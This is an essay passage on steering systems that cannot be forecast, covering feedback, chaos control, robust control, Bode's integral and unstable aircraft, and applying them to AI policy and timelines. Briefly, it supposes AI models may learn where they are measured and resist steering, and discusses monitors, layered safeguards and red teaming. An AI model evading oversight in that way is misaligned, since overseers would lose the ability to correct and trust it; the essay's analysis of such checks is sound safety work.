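# Steering outcomes that cannot be forecast, from control theory and adaptive management to the AI transition

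## Why a system can be steered without being forecast

Forecasting a system means saying in advance what path it will take. Steering it means acting on it, usually repeatedly, so that it stays within or moves towards some range of states. A system can be steered without an accurate forecast. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height through gusts that nobody predicted, and fisheries agencies set catches every year for stocks whose future size they can only guess at. Similarly, a government that cannot say where a technology is going may still be able to direct it.

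Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering, explains how a system can be steered without being forecast. Ecologists and economists have developed their own methods for the same problem. The problem has become pressing with the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and exceed people at most work, together with its effects on society. Forecasts of the transition's timing differ by decades, so if good steering required good forecasts, people could do little to influence how it goes.

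### Feedback

The basic tool is feedback, which means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to choose the next action. The controller is the person, organization or device that turns measurements into actions, such as an autopilot, a fisheries agency or a regulator. In a heated house, the controller is the thermostat. If the owner sets it to 20 °C, it switches the heating on when the temperature falls to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. It does this without information about tomorrow's weather, the insulation in the walls or whether someone will leave a window open. On a cold night, the boiler runs for longer. The owner can predict the indoor temperature next Tuesday evening, but not when the boiler will run or how much the fuel will cost, because those still depend on the weather.

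A heating timer, by contrast, runs the boiler from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature. Engineers call this open-loop control, because no measurement comes back to the controller, and they call feedback closed-loop control. The timer works well only if the weather is roughly what the owner expected, so it depends on a forecast in a way the thermostat does not.

Steering by feedback still requires predicting which way the next action will push the system, and roughly how hard. Whoever fitted the thermostat, for example, knew that burning gas warms the room. But the prediction covers only a short time, and the next measurement corrects it before the error can build up.

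### Holding a chaotic system near a chosen orbit

A room is an easy case, because its temperature drifts slowly and settles by itself. Unstable systems are harder: in them a small deviation grows by itself unless something corrects it. Chaotic systems follow a fixed rule and never settle, and small differences between two starting points grow until any long-range forecast is worthless. A standard example is the logistic map, which produces each value of a number $x$ between 0 and 1 from the one before:

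$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

At $r = 3.9$ the sequence jumps around without ever repeating. If it landed exactly on $x^* = 1 - 1/3.9 \approx 0.7436$, it would stay there, but near that point each step reverses the sign of any deviation and multiplies its size by 1.9. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in just over twenty steps.

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to stabilize a chaotic system. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are cycles that the system would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, but the slightest disturbance drives it away from them. The controller picks one orbit and works out how deviations from it grow and how a small change in an adjustable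 parameter moves the system when it is nearby. It then waits until the system comes close to the orbit by itself, and adjusts the parameter slightly at each step to cancel the deviation.

On the logistic map the parameter is $r$, and the nudge follows from the formula in *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016):

$$\delta r_n = r\,\frac{(2x^* - 1)(x_n - x^*)}{x^*(1 - x^*)}$$

For $r = 3.9$ this comes to about ten times the deviation. Suppose the system is at 0.7446, which is 0.001 too high. Without a correction, it moves to 0.7417, almost twice as far from the target on the other side. If the controller raises $r$ to 3.91 for that one step, a change of about 0.25%, the system moves to the target, 0.7436. If the required change exceeds a preset ceiling, the controller leaves $r$ at 3.9 and waits. With a ceiling of 0.01, the target window is only 0.002 wide, and the system can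 take hundreds of steps to enter it.

The instability that ruins the forecast also lets a controller steer the system with little effort. In a system that already follows a stable cycle, small changes to the parameter shift that cycle only slightly, whereas a chaotic system offers a huge choice of orbits and responds strongly to small pushes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* carries the motto "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The controller can also act on just one part of the system. In simulations for *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017), nudges to a logistic map at $r = 3.9$ were enough to settle a six-dimensional system of oscillators that the map was driving. *Fuzzy Control of Chaos* describes a variant that doesn't need the full local analysis and computes its corrections from a single measured variable.

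All this proves that steering without a long-range forecast is possible, but the method has obvious gaps as a recipe for societies. It can only hold the system to orbits the system already contains, and convergence is often slow. Most importantly, it relies on waiting, which does no harm when a trajectory keeps returning to the same neighbourhood, but history mostly does not return to earlier states.

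### How much a controller must find out

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a number on what a controller has to learn. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. What the controller learns by measuring is the mutual information, $I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) - H(X,C)$, where $C$ is the controller's own state and $H(X,C)$ is the entropy of the two together. It is zero if the controller has not looked. Writing $\Delta H$ for the entropy that control removes from the system, their limit is

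$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

Feedback can reduce uncertainty about a system by more than the best action taken without measuring, but the extra reduction is at most the information the controller gains by measuring. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole with constant total entropy. Any entropy that leaves the system must either appear elsewhere in the whole or be offset by drawing on the correlation that the measurement created, which a controller that doesn't measure lacks.

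Their one-bit example works like a lamp behind a closed door, on or off with equal probability, and a button that flips it. The aim is to have the lamp off. Without looking, the odds stay even whether or not the button is pressed, so the reduction in uncertainty is $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information, presses only if the lamp is on, and removes one bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is right nine times in ten, the controller gains 0.53 bits, the lamp ends up off with probability 0.9, and the uncertainty falls by the same 0.53 bits. If there is also a circuit breaker that cuts the power, throwing it turns the lamp off whatever its state, so acting without looking removes the whole bit and looking first adds nothing. A controller that measures poorly may therefore still succeed if it has an action that works whatever state the system is in.

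Applying the limit to the logistic map shows why steering can be so much easier than forecasting. Chaos stretches any interval of possible values by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ per step on average, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the number of bits of uncertainty the system adds at each step. When every available setting of $r$ is chaotic, the best choice for a controller that cannot observe the system is the setting with the smallest $\lambda$. Touchette and Lloyd show that to hold the system, a controller must gain at least that many bits of information at every step.

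In a system that doubles its deviations each step ($\lambda = 1$), forecasting thirty steps ahead within some tolerance requires a starting measurement about a billion times finer than that tolerance. Holding the system within the same tolerance for thirty steps requires a measurement at each step that is only twice as fine as the tolerance. Both tasks take thirty bits of information, but the controller collects them one per step, so it never needs a measurement as precise as the forecaster's.

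Entropy measures only how widely the possible states spread. The same button could keep the lamp always on just as well, so the limit has no bearing on whether anyone has chosen a good target. The limit is also only the most that measurement can help, and a poorly designed controller may never reach it. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, leaves controllers with memory, learning or adaptation to future work.

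### Three strategies

Robust control means choosing one response that works for a whole range of possible systems, called the uncertainty set, without finding out which one is real. For example, a driver following an unfamiliar lorry in fog leaves a gap long enough for the worst brakes and the wettest road that seem possible. The drawback is that the gap is usually longer than necessary. The guarantee also covers only the uncertainty set, so it does not cover black ice that the driver never considered.

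Adaptive management, which developed in fisheries and ecology, means stating rival models of a system, acting, monitoring the result and revising how much to trust each model. A gardener whose tomatoes are failing may suspect too little water or too little light. Watering one plant more and moving another to a sunnier spot treats the problem and helps show which explanation is right. The method works better with a dozen plants than with one, because a wrong guess could kill the only plant.

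A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Someone who hands their car keys to the host when they arrive at a party does not need to forecast how much wine there will be. They only need to know that their judgement will be worse at midnight than at eight. The device guards against this failing in the controller, whereas robust control and adaptive management deal with ignorance about the system. But it still binds when circumstances change, for example if a guest falls ill and needs driving to hospital.

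### The disputed dates of the AI transition

How much this matters for AI depends on whether the AI transition is hard to forecast, and the published dates suggest that it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The survey asked about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the year in which they expected most of the panel to agree that such a system existed. The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert named 2050, with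 a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes scenarios and models of AI progress, expects far earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

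The date for an AI researcher does not contradict the panel's, because it concerns a single line of work. The white-collar milestone is closer to the panel's. It demands more skill, because AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, yet its date is much earlier. Some of the gap comes from the conditions. The panel's definition includes a price ceiling and a majority vote that may lag behind events, while Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These differences can hardly account for two decades.

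The early forecasters' dates have also moved both earlier and later. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a story of AI rapidly taking over research, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The jump in November came after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their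 model had given that less than a 4% chance.

Past accuracy favours the earlier dates, but only weakly. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters' predictions were much too slow, AI experts' were too slow, and company leaders' were slightly too fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, but before the survey closed a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores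 imply for the rest of the economy, so another year of accurate short-range forecasts may not bring their dates together.

Better forecasters may not close the gap soon either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change another, among the remaining challenges. Steering depends on such questions. Gould and Bostock (2026) tried to answer one in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model to test a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. People who disagree about when superintelligence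 will arrive can still use such an estimate, but it is only as good as the model behind it, and the AI Futures Project's modelling had just failed to anticipate the November speed-up.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, argues that society may need the option to buy time because it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for pacing the whole field do not yet exist.

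### Six assumptions

The thermostat and the chaos controller work because conditions are favorable. Whether robust control, adaptive management or commitment devices can steer the AI transition depends on six assumptions.

1. There is a trustworthy measure. A thermometer next to the oven keeps the rest of the house cold, and much of what people can measure about AI is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters.
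2. The controller has enough power to act. No thermostat can make up for a heater that is too small, and a regulator without the authority to stop anything is in the same position.
3. The response is faster than the growth. On the logistic map the correction arrives within a single step, before the deviation has multiplied; any delay lets it grow further.
4. Errors are survivable. A chaotic trajectory that escapes will pass the target again, but some mistakes with AI might leave nobody in a position to try again.
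5. The controllers act together. A heater set to 24 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C in the same room will fight each other all day, and several rival companies and governments have their hands on AI.
6. The system does not work against being steered. A room never learns where the thermometer hangs. Companies under regulation do learn such things, and AI models may.

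## Robust control: one response for many possible systems

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for any system with linear equations, in which doubling a push doubles its effect. In this method, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a filter continually estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule uses the estimate to determine the action. Together they minimize the average of squared deviations plus squared control effort. But the calculation assumes the equations are exactly right, and no real system matches its equations exactly.

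Engineers therefore wanted to know the safety margins of an LQG controller, meaning how far the real system can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. When a controller can measure every variable without noise, the optimal rule keeps the system stable even if the actuators (the motors, valves or rudders that carry out its commands) have little more than half the strength that the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once the controller needs the filter.

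The proof is a single counterexample, an unstable system with two variables of which the controller measures one. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by its modelled strength, $q$ the weight that the designer puts on deviations, and $\sigma$ the intensity of the noise. By Doyle's formulas, the loop becomes unstable once

$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$$

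When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes is enough to destabilize the system, and when both are 1,000, an actuator just 0.1% stronger is enough. No choice of settings raises the limit above 6.25%, although each of these controllers is optimal for its model. Engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to error.

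In *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for a graduate course on feedback, Recht (2026) traces the fragility to the filter. The filter uses the model to interpret each measurement, so a mistake in the model corrupts both the estimate and the action. Many LQG controllers still work well. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, and in this example assuming very strong noise at the actuator restores nearly all the lost margin. But the designer has to check each case, because a controller that is optimal for one system may fail on very similar systems.

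### Designing for a set of models

Robust control accounts for the model's error from the start of the design. The designer chooses a nominal model, which is a best guess at the system, and bounds how far the real system could differ from it. The systems within that bound form the uncertainty set, and the designer designs for the worst one.

A common way to write the set is

$$\tilde G = (1 + W\Delta)\,G$$

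Here $G$ is the nominal model, $\tilde G$ is the real system, $\Delta$ is an unknown error of size less than 1, and $W$ is a weight that sets how large the error may be at each frequency. $W$ limits how far the ratio of the real response to the modelled one can differ from 1 (Frazzoli, *Robust Stability*, 2011). If a thruster delivers between 80% and 120% of its rated force, $W$ is 0.2. The weight usually rises with frequency, because models tend to be more accurate for slow changes than for fast ones (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*). A crane model may accurately predict how the load follows a slow turn, but not how the cable quivers when the driver brakes hard.

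To check a whole set at once, engineers use the small-gain theorem. They divide the loop into a known part $M$ and an unknown part $\Delta$, each stable by itself. If a signal always comes back weaker after one trip round the loop, every disturbance dies out. In symbols, the loop is stable whenever

$$\|M\|_\infty \, \|\Delta\|_\infty < 1$$

The H-infinity norm, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, is the largest factor by which a system amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency.

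A microphone and a loudspeaker are in the same hall. The amplifier multiplies the sound by 4, which is $M$. The fraction of the loudspeaker's sound that returns to the microphone is $\Delta$, which nobody has measured. If the hall returns at most a fifth, each trip multiplies the sound by at most 0.8. A cough of strength 1 comes back as at most 0.8, then at most 0.64, and the cough and all its echoes add up to no more than 5. If someone takes down the curtains and the hall might now return 0.3, the bound on each trip rises to 1.2, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the system will stay quiet. It may still stay quiet, since an echo that arrives out of step with the original sound partly cancels it.

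NASA's lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) also proves a converse. If the set contains every stable error up to a given size, and the product of the two bounds exceeds 1, then at least one error in the set makes the loop unstable. The proof constructs that error by finding the frequency that $M$ amplifies most, then choosing the error's strength and timing so that the signal returns undiminished and in step. Engineers can put this error into a detailed simulation to see its effects. Real errors often have more structure than the set assumes, and LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the small-gain theorem does not use that structure. The test can therefore reject a system that no real error would make unstable.

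### What H-infinity design minimizes, and what caution costs

Applied to the set above, with a controller $K$, the theorem guarantees stability if the nominal loop is stable and

$$\|WT\|_\infty \le 1, \qquad T = \frac{GK}{1+GK}$$

$T$ describes how strongly the system's output follows commands at each frequency. Its counterpart, $S = 1/(1+GK)$, is the share of a disturbance that remains under feedback. H-infinity design minimizes the highest peak of a chosen weighted response. LQG instead minimizes an average over the expected noise, so the resulting controller can have a high peak at a frequency where little noise is expected.

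Minimizing $\|WT\|_\infty$ alone would produce a controller that tolerates large model errors but does little to suppress disturbances. Designers therefore add a second weight, $W_p$, which specifies how strongly to suppress disturbances at each frequency, and minimize the peak of $W_pS$ and $WT$ together. Keeping performance acceptable for every system in the set requires a stricter condition than keeping them all stable. The course notes *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* give this condition as $|W_pS| + |WT| < 1$ at every frequency.

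NASA compares a slow and a fast controller for a system whose model may be 10% wrong about slow changes and increasingly wrong about faster ones. The lecture's formulas give the error at each controller's top speed and the disturbance that remains.

| | Slow controller | Fast controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest oscillation it handles | about 1 per second | about 5 per second |
| Possible model error at that speed | 32% | 150% |
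| $\|WT\|_\infty$ | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Error it tolerates, relative to the assumed bound | 3.3 times | 0.7 times |
| Share left of a disturbance that repeats every two seconds | 45% | 4% |

The fast controller is much better if the model is right. It also passes the older check of phase margin, which measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate. Its phase margin is 76 degrees, while designers commonly require 30, according to *Limitations for SISO systems*. But its guarantee covers only errors up to 70% of the assumed bound. NASA constructed an error just above that size that makes the loop oscillate forever, about 32 times a second. At that frequency, the assumed error is almost ten times the model's own response, so the fast controller is relying on a model that barely describes the system there.

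No design can fully avoid the trade-off, because $S + T = 1$ at every frequency. At frequencies where a poor model forces $T$ close to zero, $S$ is close to one, and disturbances affect the system almost as much as they would without a controller. The slow controller leaves fast disturbances uncorrected, which is tolerable for a system that settles by itself. It would not work for an unstable aircraft, whose controller must act faster than the deviation grows.

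### Does uncertainty call for gentler action?

The slow controller seems to support a familiar rule of thumb, that people who know less should do less. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, gave economists the classic argument for it. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out a version in which a central bank wants to bring $y$, the deviation of inflation from its target, to zero:

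$$y = x - (k + \varepsilon)\,r + u$$

The bank observes a deviation $x$ and raises interest rates by $r$. It expects each point of the rise to lower inflation by $k$, but the true effect differs by an unknown $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Other shocks, $u$, come on top. The response with the smallest expected squared miss is

$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma_k^2/k}$$

Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, $k$ is 1 and the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A rise of 2 points would hit the target on average, but a rise of 1.6 points minimizes the expected squared miss, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8, leaving aside $u$. The smaller rise does better because the action's effect is uncertain, and a larger action adds more noise. Uncertainty about $u$ doesn't affect the choice, because the bank's action doesn't change $u$.

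*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the economist and central banker Alan Blinder as advising policymakers to work out the right response as if they were certain, "and then do less". Williams, writing from within the Federal Reserve, defended caution on similar grounds in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (2013).

Brainard's bank knows the probabilities, but a bank that knows only a range for the effect of its policy can choose the response with the smallest worst-case loss. Barlevy shows that this response is $x$ divided by the midpoint of the range. In the example, the response is the full 2 points for a range from 0.5 to 1.5, 1.3 points for a range from 0.5 to 2.5, and 2.5 points for a range from 0.1 to 1.5, so uncertainty can weaken or strengthen the response. If the range includes negative values, meaning that the policy might backfire, the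 robust response is to do nothing. Lowering the bottom of the last range from 0.1 to −0.1 therefore cuts the response from 2.5 points to zero. Barlevy considers such jumps a drawback of the method, since a tiny change in one extreme case can overturn a policy that does well in most others.

Critics such as the economist Christopher Sims say that policymakers should instead assign their own best probabilities and minimize expected loss. In experiments, though, many people avoid bets with unknown odds in a way that no fixed set of probabilities can explain. Barlevy concludes that neither approach is inherently correct when nobody knows the probabilities, and that guarding against the worst case is partly a matter of taste.

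Other economists found that robust policy is often more forceful than ordinary policy. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) studied a central bank that wants steady inflation, output and interest rates, and knows two parameters of the economy only within ranges. Its robust rule generally reacts more strongly to inflation and output than the rule for known parameters, because the worst case is an economy in which shocks do the most damage and a weak response leads to large losses. Giannoni notes that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, and Ulf Söderström, reached similar results with other models. In a later paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, he found that the stronger response remains likely when the bank is also unsure about the shocks. Using one model of the US economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that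 guarding against one-off shifts in parameters called for stronger action than the standard rule, while guarding against the worst errors in the model's dynamics called for weaker action.

In Brainard's problem, the bank responds less strongly because it is uncertain about the effect of its action. If it knows that effect exactly but is uncertain how fast the remaining problem grows, the best response is stronger than it would be without uncertainty. Suppose a response of $r$ to a deviation of $x$ leaves a deviation of $x - r$, which becomes $a(x - r)$ in the next period. The bank wants to minimise the expected sum of the squares of $r$ and these two remaining deviations. If $a$ is certain to be 1, the best response to a deviation of 2 is 1.33. If $a$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the best response rises to 1.5, although the average of $a$ is still 1.

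AI policy involves uncertainty both about what an action will do and about how fast a problem will grow without one. If one company pauses, the pause may reduce the danger or hand the lead to a less careful rival, so people disagree even about the sign of the effect. We also don't know how fast an uncorrected problem would grow. People who say we know too little to act are usually thinking of a different unknown from people who say we know too little to wait, and they can't make progress until they say which one they mean.

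### A control stack for AI

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes that control theory become central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier argues that much of the field's evidence concerns particular models and is hard to generalize, and that researchers have no common scheme for working out how one safeguard affects another.

Perrier's answer to the second complaint is the Alignment Control Stack, which divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers. The lowest four are hardware, system software, AI frameworks and model architecture. The next three are training, behaviour and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The top three are preferences and rewards, interactions among several AI systems or with people, and effects on society. For each layer, Perrier lists what people can measure, what they can adjust and where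 the adjustments fall short. For instance, engineers can regulate a chip's voltage, but no hardware control repairs faulty software. A filter can block harmful outputs, but it may miss a new kind, and poor training data, one layer below, can undermine it. The stack is useful as a checklist for finding gaps between safeguards, even without any mathematics.

For the first complaint, the lack of general results, Perrier offers a toy model that links training to behaviour:

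$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

The vector $w_t$ holds the AI model's parameters at step $t$, $u_t$ is the training update, and $y_t$ is a score for safety or performance. The vector $c$ maps the parameters to the score, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. Perrier applies LQG control and cites the theorem that its filter and feedback rule are jointly optimal. However, Perrier does not test the example in an experiment, and Doyle found that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

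With a single parameter, the loop has a decent margin for error. It stays stable even if $c$ is up to twice as large as the designer assumes, though it diverges if $c$ has the opposite sign. Having more parameters creates a worse problem, because a single score responds to only one combination of them and random drift in all the other directions accumulates unseen. If the noise pushes the parameters in more than one direction, the equation for the filter's steady state has no solution. Real AI developers also face the opposite information problem from the toy model. They can read every parameter of their models exactly, but they don't know $c$, or whether anything so simple connects the parameters to behaviour.

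Perrier responds to the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods by arguing that engineers developed robust and stochastic control for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield safety bounds. An approximate model can do this if someone can say how wrong it might be. Perrier also gives equations for two AI systems that influence each other but doesn't solve them for any case, and leaves finding faithful and tractable models of AI agents to future research. The paper makes a reasonable case for trying control theory on AI, but it doesn't demonstrate a working controller.

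### Who could bound the error?

A bound on the error is easiest to find when known facts determine the set of possibilities. Barlevy illustrates this with an old puzzle about a hiker who walks one mile into a forest from a straight road, takes a nap and wakes with no idea which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following the full circle around the starting point guarantees reaching the road within 7.28 miles. The best possible route lowers that maximum to 6.40 miles. Both figures depend on knowing that the road is one mile away. If the hiker had also forgotten the distance and could put no upper limit on it, no route could guarantee reaching the road within a fixed number of miles.

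Engineers usually get their bounds from the system itself, by shaking the structure, measuring many copies of a part and flying prototypes. Economists estimate theirs from past data, and Barlevy calls the resulting range "an artificial construct", because the analyst excludes some values while admitting others that are almost identical. For future AI, the past data come from a different system. Developers can test the models they have, but an error bound for today's model may not hold for its successor. For example, the speed-up of November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in the AI Futures Project's model, so an uncertainty set that left out the least likely 5% of outcomes would have excluded it.

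Society's response is even harder to bound because there is only one society to observe, and its reaction depends on people's expectations, which policy changes. Widening the set of possible responses until it surely contains the true one doesn't help. In Barlevy's model, whenever the range is wide enough to include policies that backfire, the robust choice is to do nothing, however large the problem is. An AI policymaker who admits every conceivable scenario likewise finds a worst case for every option and has no way to choose.

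Robust control has better prospects in the lower layers of the stack, where people can impose a bound without estimating one. A data centre can't draw more power than its supply delivers, and a properly isolated program can't contact a server that its permissions rule out. A controller that learns from its results might also narrow the set of possible systems over time. But a limit on computing power only indirectly limits what an AI system does, especially if developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

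### Margins, redundancy and tests at the extremes

People who can't bound $\Delta$ can still make some use of the small-gain theorem by making $M$ smaller. In the hall with the loudspeaker, turning the amplifier down from 4 to 2 doubles the echo that the system can tolerate, whatever the actual echo is. The equivalent for AI is to limit how much damage an error can do before someone catches it, with spending caps on AI agents, human approval for irreversible steps or a release to a few thousand users before a few million. These measures reduce performance even when nothing goes wrong, just as the slow controller leaves 45% of a disturbance that the fast one would nearly eliminate. The analogy doesn't establish how large the margin should be.

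Redundancy also works without a model of the whole system. If each of three safeguards misses one failure in ten, and they miss independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. If the same flaw defeats all three, one in ten still gets through. A monitor built from the same AI model as the system it checks may well have the same blind spots. Perrier's stack can help because two safeguards in different layers, such as an output filter and a restriction on network access, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

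The third substitute is testing at the extremes. NASA's method of constructing the worst error and simulating it roughly resembles red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. But in control engineering, if the small-gain condition holds, no error of the stated kind and size can make the loop unstable. Red teaming offers no such guarantee, because even when testers find nothing, inputs they did not try may still make the model misbehave.

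In Recht's account, AI developers build first and fix bugs as they appear, while control theorists want a proof before anyone builds. He doubts that mathematics was ever the main source of robustness, even in control engineering, and thinks it comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. Years of piloting are feasible for an aircraft, which is still the same aircraft when the trials end, but an AI model may have been replaced several times by then.

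## When the system grows faster than the response

In an unstable system, the deviation keeps growing while the controller measures, decides and acts. Control theory shows that there are limits to how well any design can cope with this.

### Bode's integral

Gunter Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, explained the basic limit in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture. It comes from a formula that carries the name of the engineer Hendrik Bode. Suppose deviations grow in proportion to $e^{pt}$ when nothing corrects them. Then every controller that stabilizes the system satisfies

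$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi p$$

where $\omega$ is frequency and $S$ is the share of a disturbance that remains under feedback. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a system that is stable without control, the integral is zero. A controller that halves disturbances over one band of frequencies must then double them over another band of equal width, or raise them by 7% over a band ten times as wide. For an unstable system the total is positive, so the harm outweighs the improvement, and the faster the growth, the larger the excess. Engineers call the growth rate $p$ an unstable pole. If a system has several, their contributions add up.

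Stein calls the quantity in the integral "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The designer could spread the dirt over high frequencies, too thinly for anyone to notice, only if the real system followed the design very precisely at those frequencies. But every physical system has an available bandwidth, a frequency above which it doesn't follow the design that precisely, so all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

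A stick of length $L$ balanced on the palm topples at the rate $p = \sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein puts the available bandwidth $\Omega$ of a person's eyes, brain and arm at about two oscillations a second, or 12.6 radians per second. Spreading the unavoidable amplification evenly over that range multiplies disturbances by $e^{\pi p/\Omega}$. The factor is 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick, but 12 for a 10-centimetre pencil, so even a small error is enough to drop the pencil.

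### The X-29

Grumman built the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, to be unstable. Its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rises, the extra lift pushes it up further. The designers wanted a little of this instability at supersonic speeds, where it improves performance, but at subsonic speeds the lift acts further forward and the instability becomes severe. The unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, so a deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds. Flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a stick about 30 centimetres long.

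The available bandwidth was about 40 rad/s. The sensors worked up to 120 rad/s and the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces up to about 70, but the fuselage began to bend at 40, and the flight computers could not reliably handle much faster signals either. Better sensors would not have helped, because the slowest parts of the loop set the limit.

From these two numbers and the performance the aircraft needed, Stein calculates that no controller could keep the worst amplification of disturbances below about 1.75. The best achievable phase margin, the loop's tolerance for extra lag, was about 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable controller. Because they relied on automated design methods, they didn't see the reason until late in the project, although a short calculation shows it. The X-29 flew only because it received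 special relief from the standard.

Stein's rule of thumb is that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. The X-29 had a ratio of only 6.7. It completed 374 test flights without incident, so falling short of the margin didn't make a crash inevitable.

### When the controls run out

Controls also have limited strength and speed. Suppose a deviation $x$ grows at the rate $px$ and the controls can reduce it at a rate of at most $U$. Once $x$ exceeds $U/p$, it keeps growing even with the controls at full strength. A controller can therefore stabilize an unstable system only for deviations below some size, whereas a stable system would recover from a large deviation by itself.

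The Saab JAS-39 Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, ran into this limit in February 1989, when a prototype crashed on landing. The pilot survived. According to Stein, the aircraft went into unstable oscillations because its control surfaces could not move fast enough to carry out the commands. Saab redesigned the control laws, lost a second aircraft in 1993 for similar reasons, and then redesigned them again, this time successfully. The Gripen's deviations grew only about half as fast as the X-29's, but this did not protect it once its control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

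Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the same way. The reactor was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Its operators let the power fall far below the legal minimum, withdrew most of the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to climb, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but this was too slow. Power doubled roughly every 0.4 seconds and reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. By Stein's figures, the growth was about a third as fast as the X-29's. He blames the designers as well as the operators, because the designers relied on a written rule against running at low power when they could have built hardware to enforce it.

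### What a delay costs

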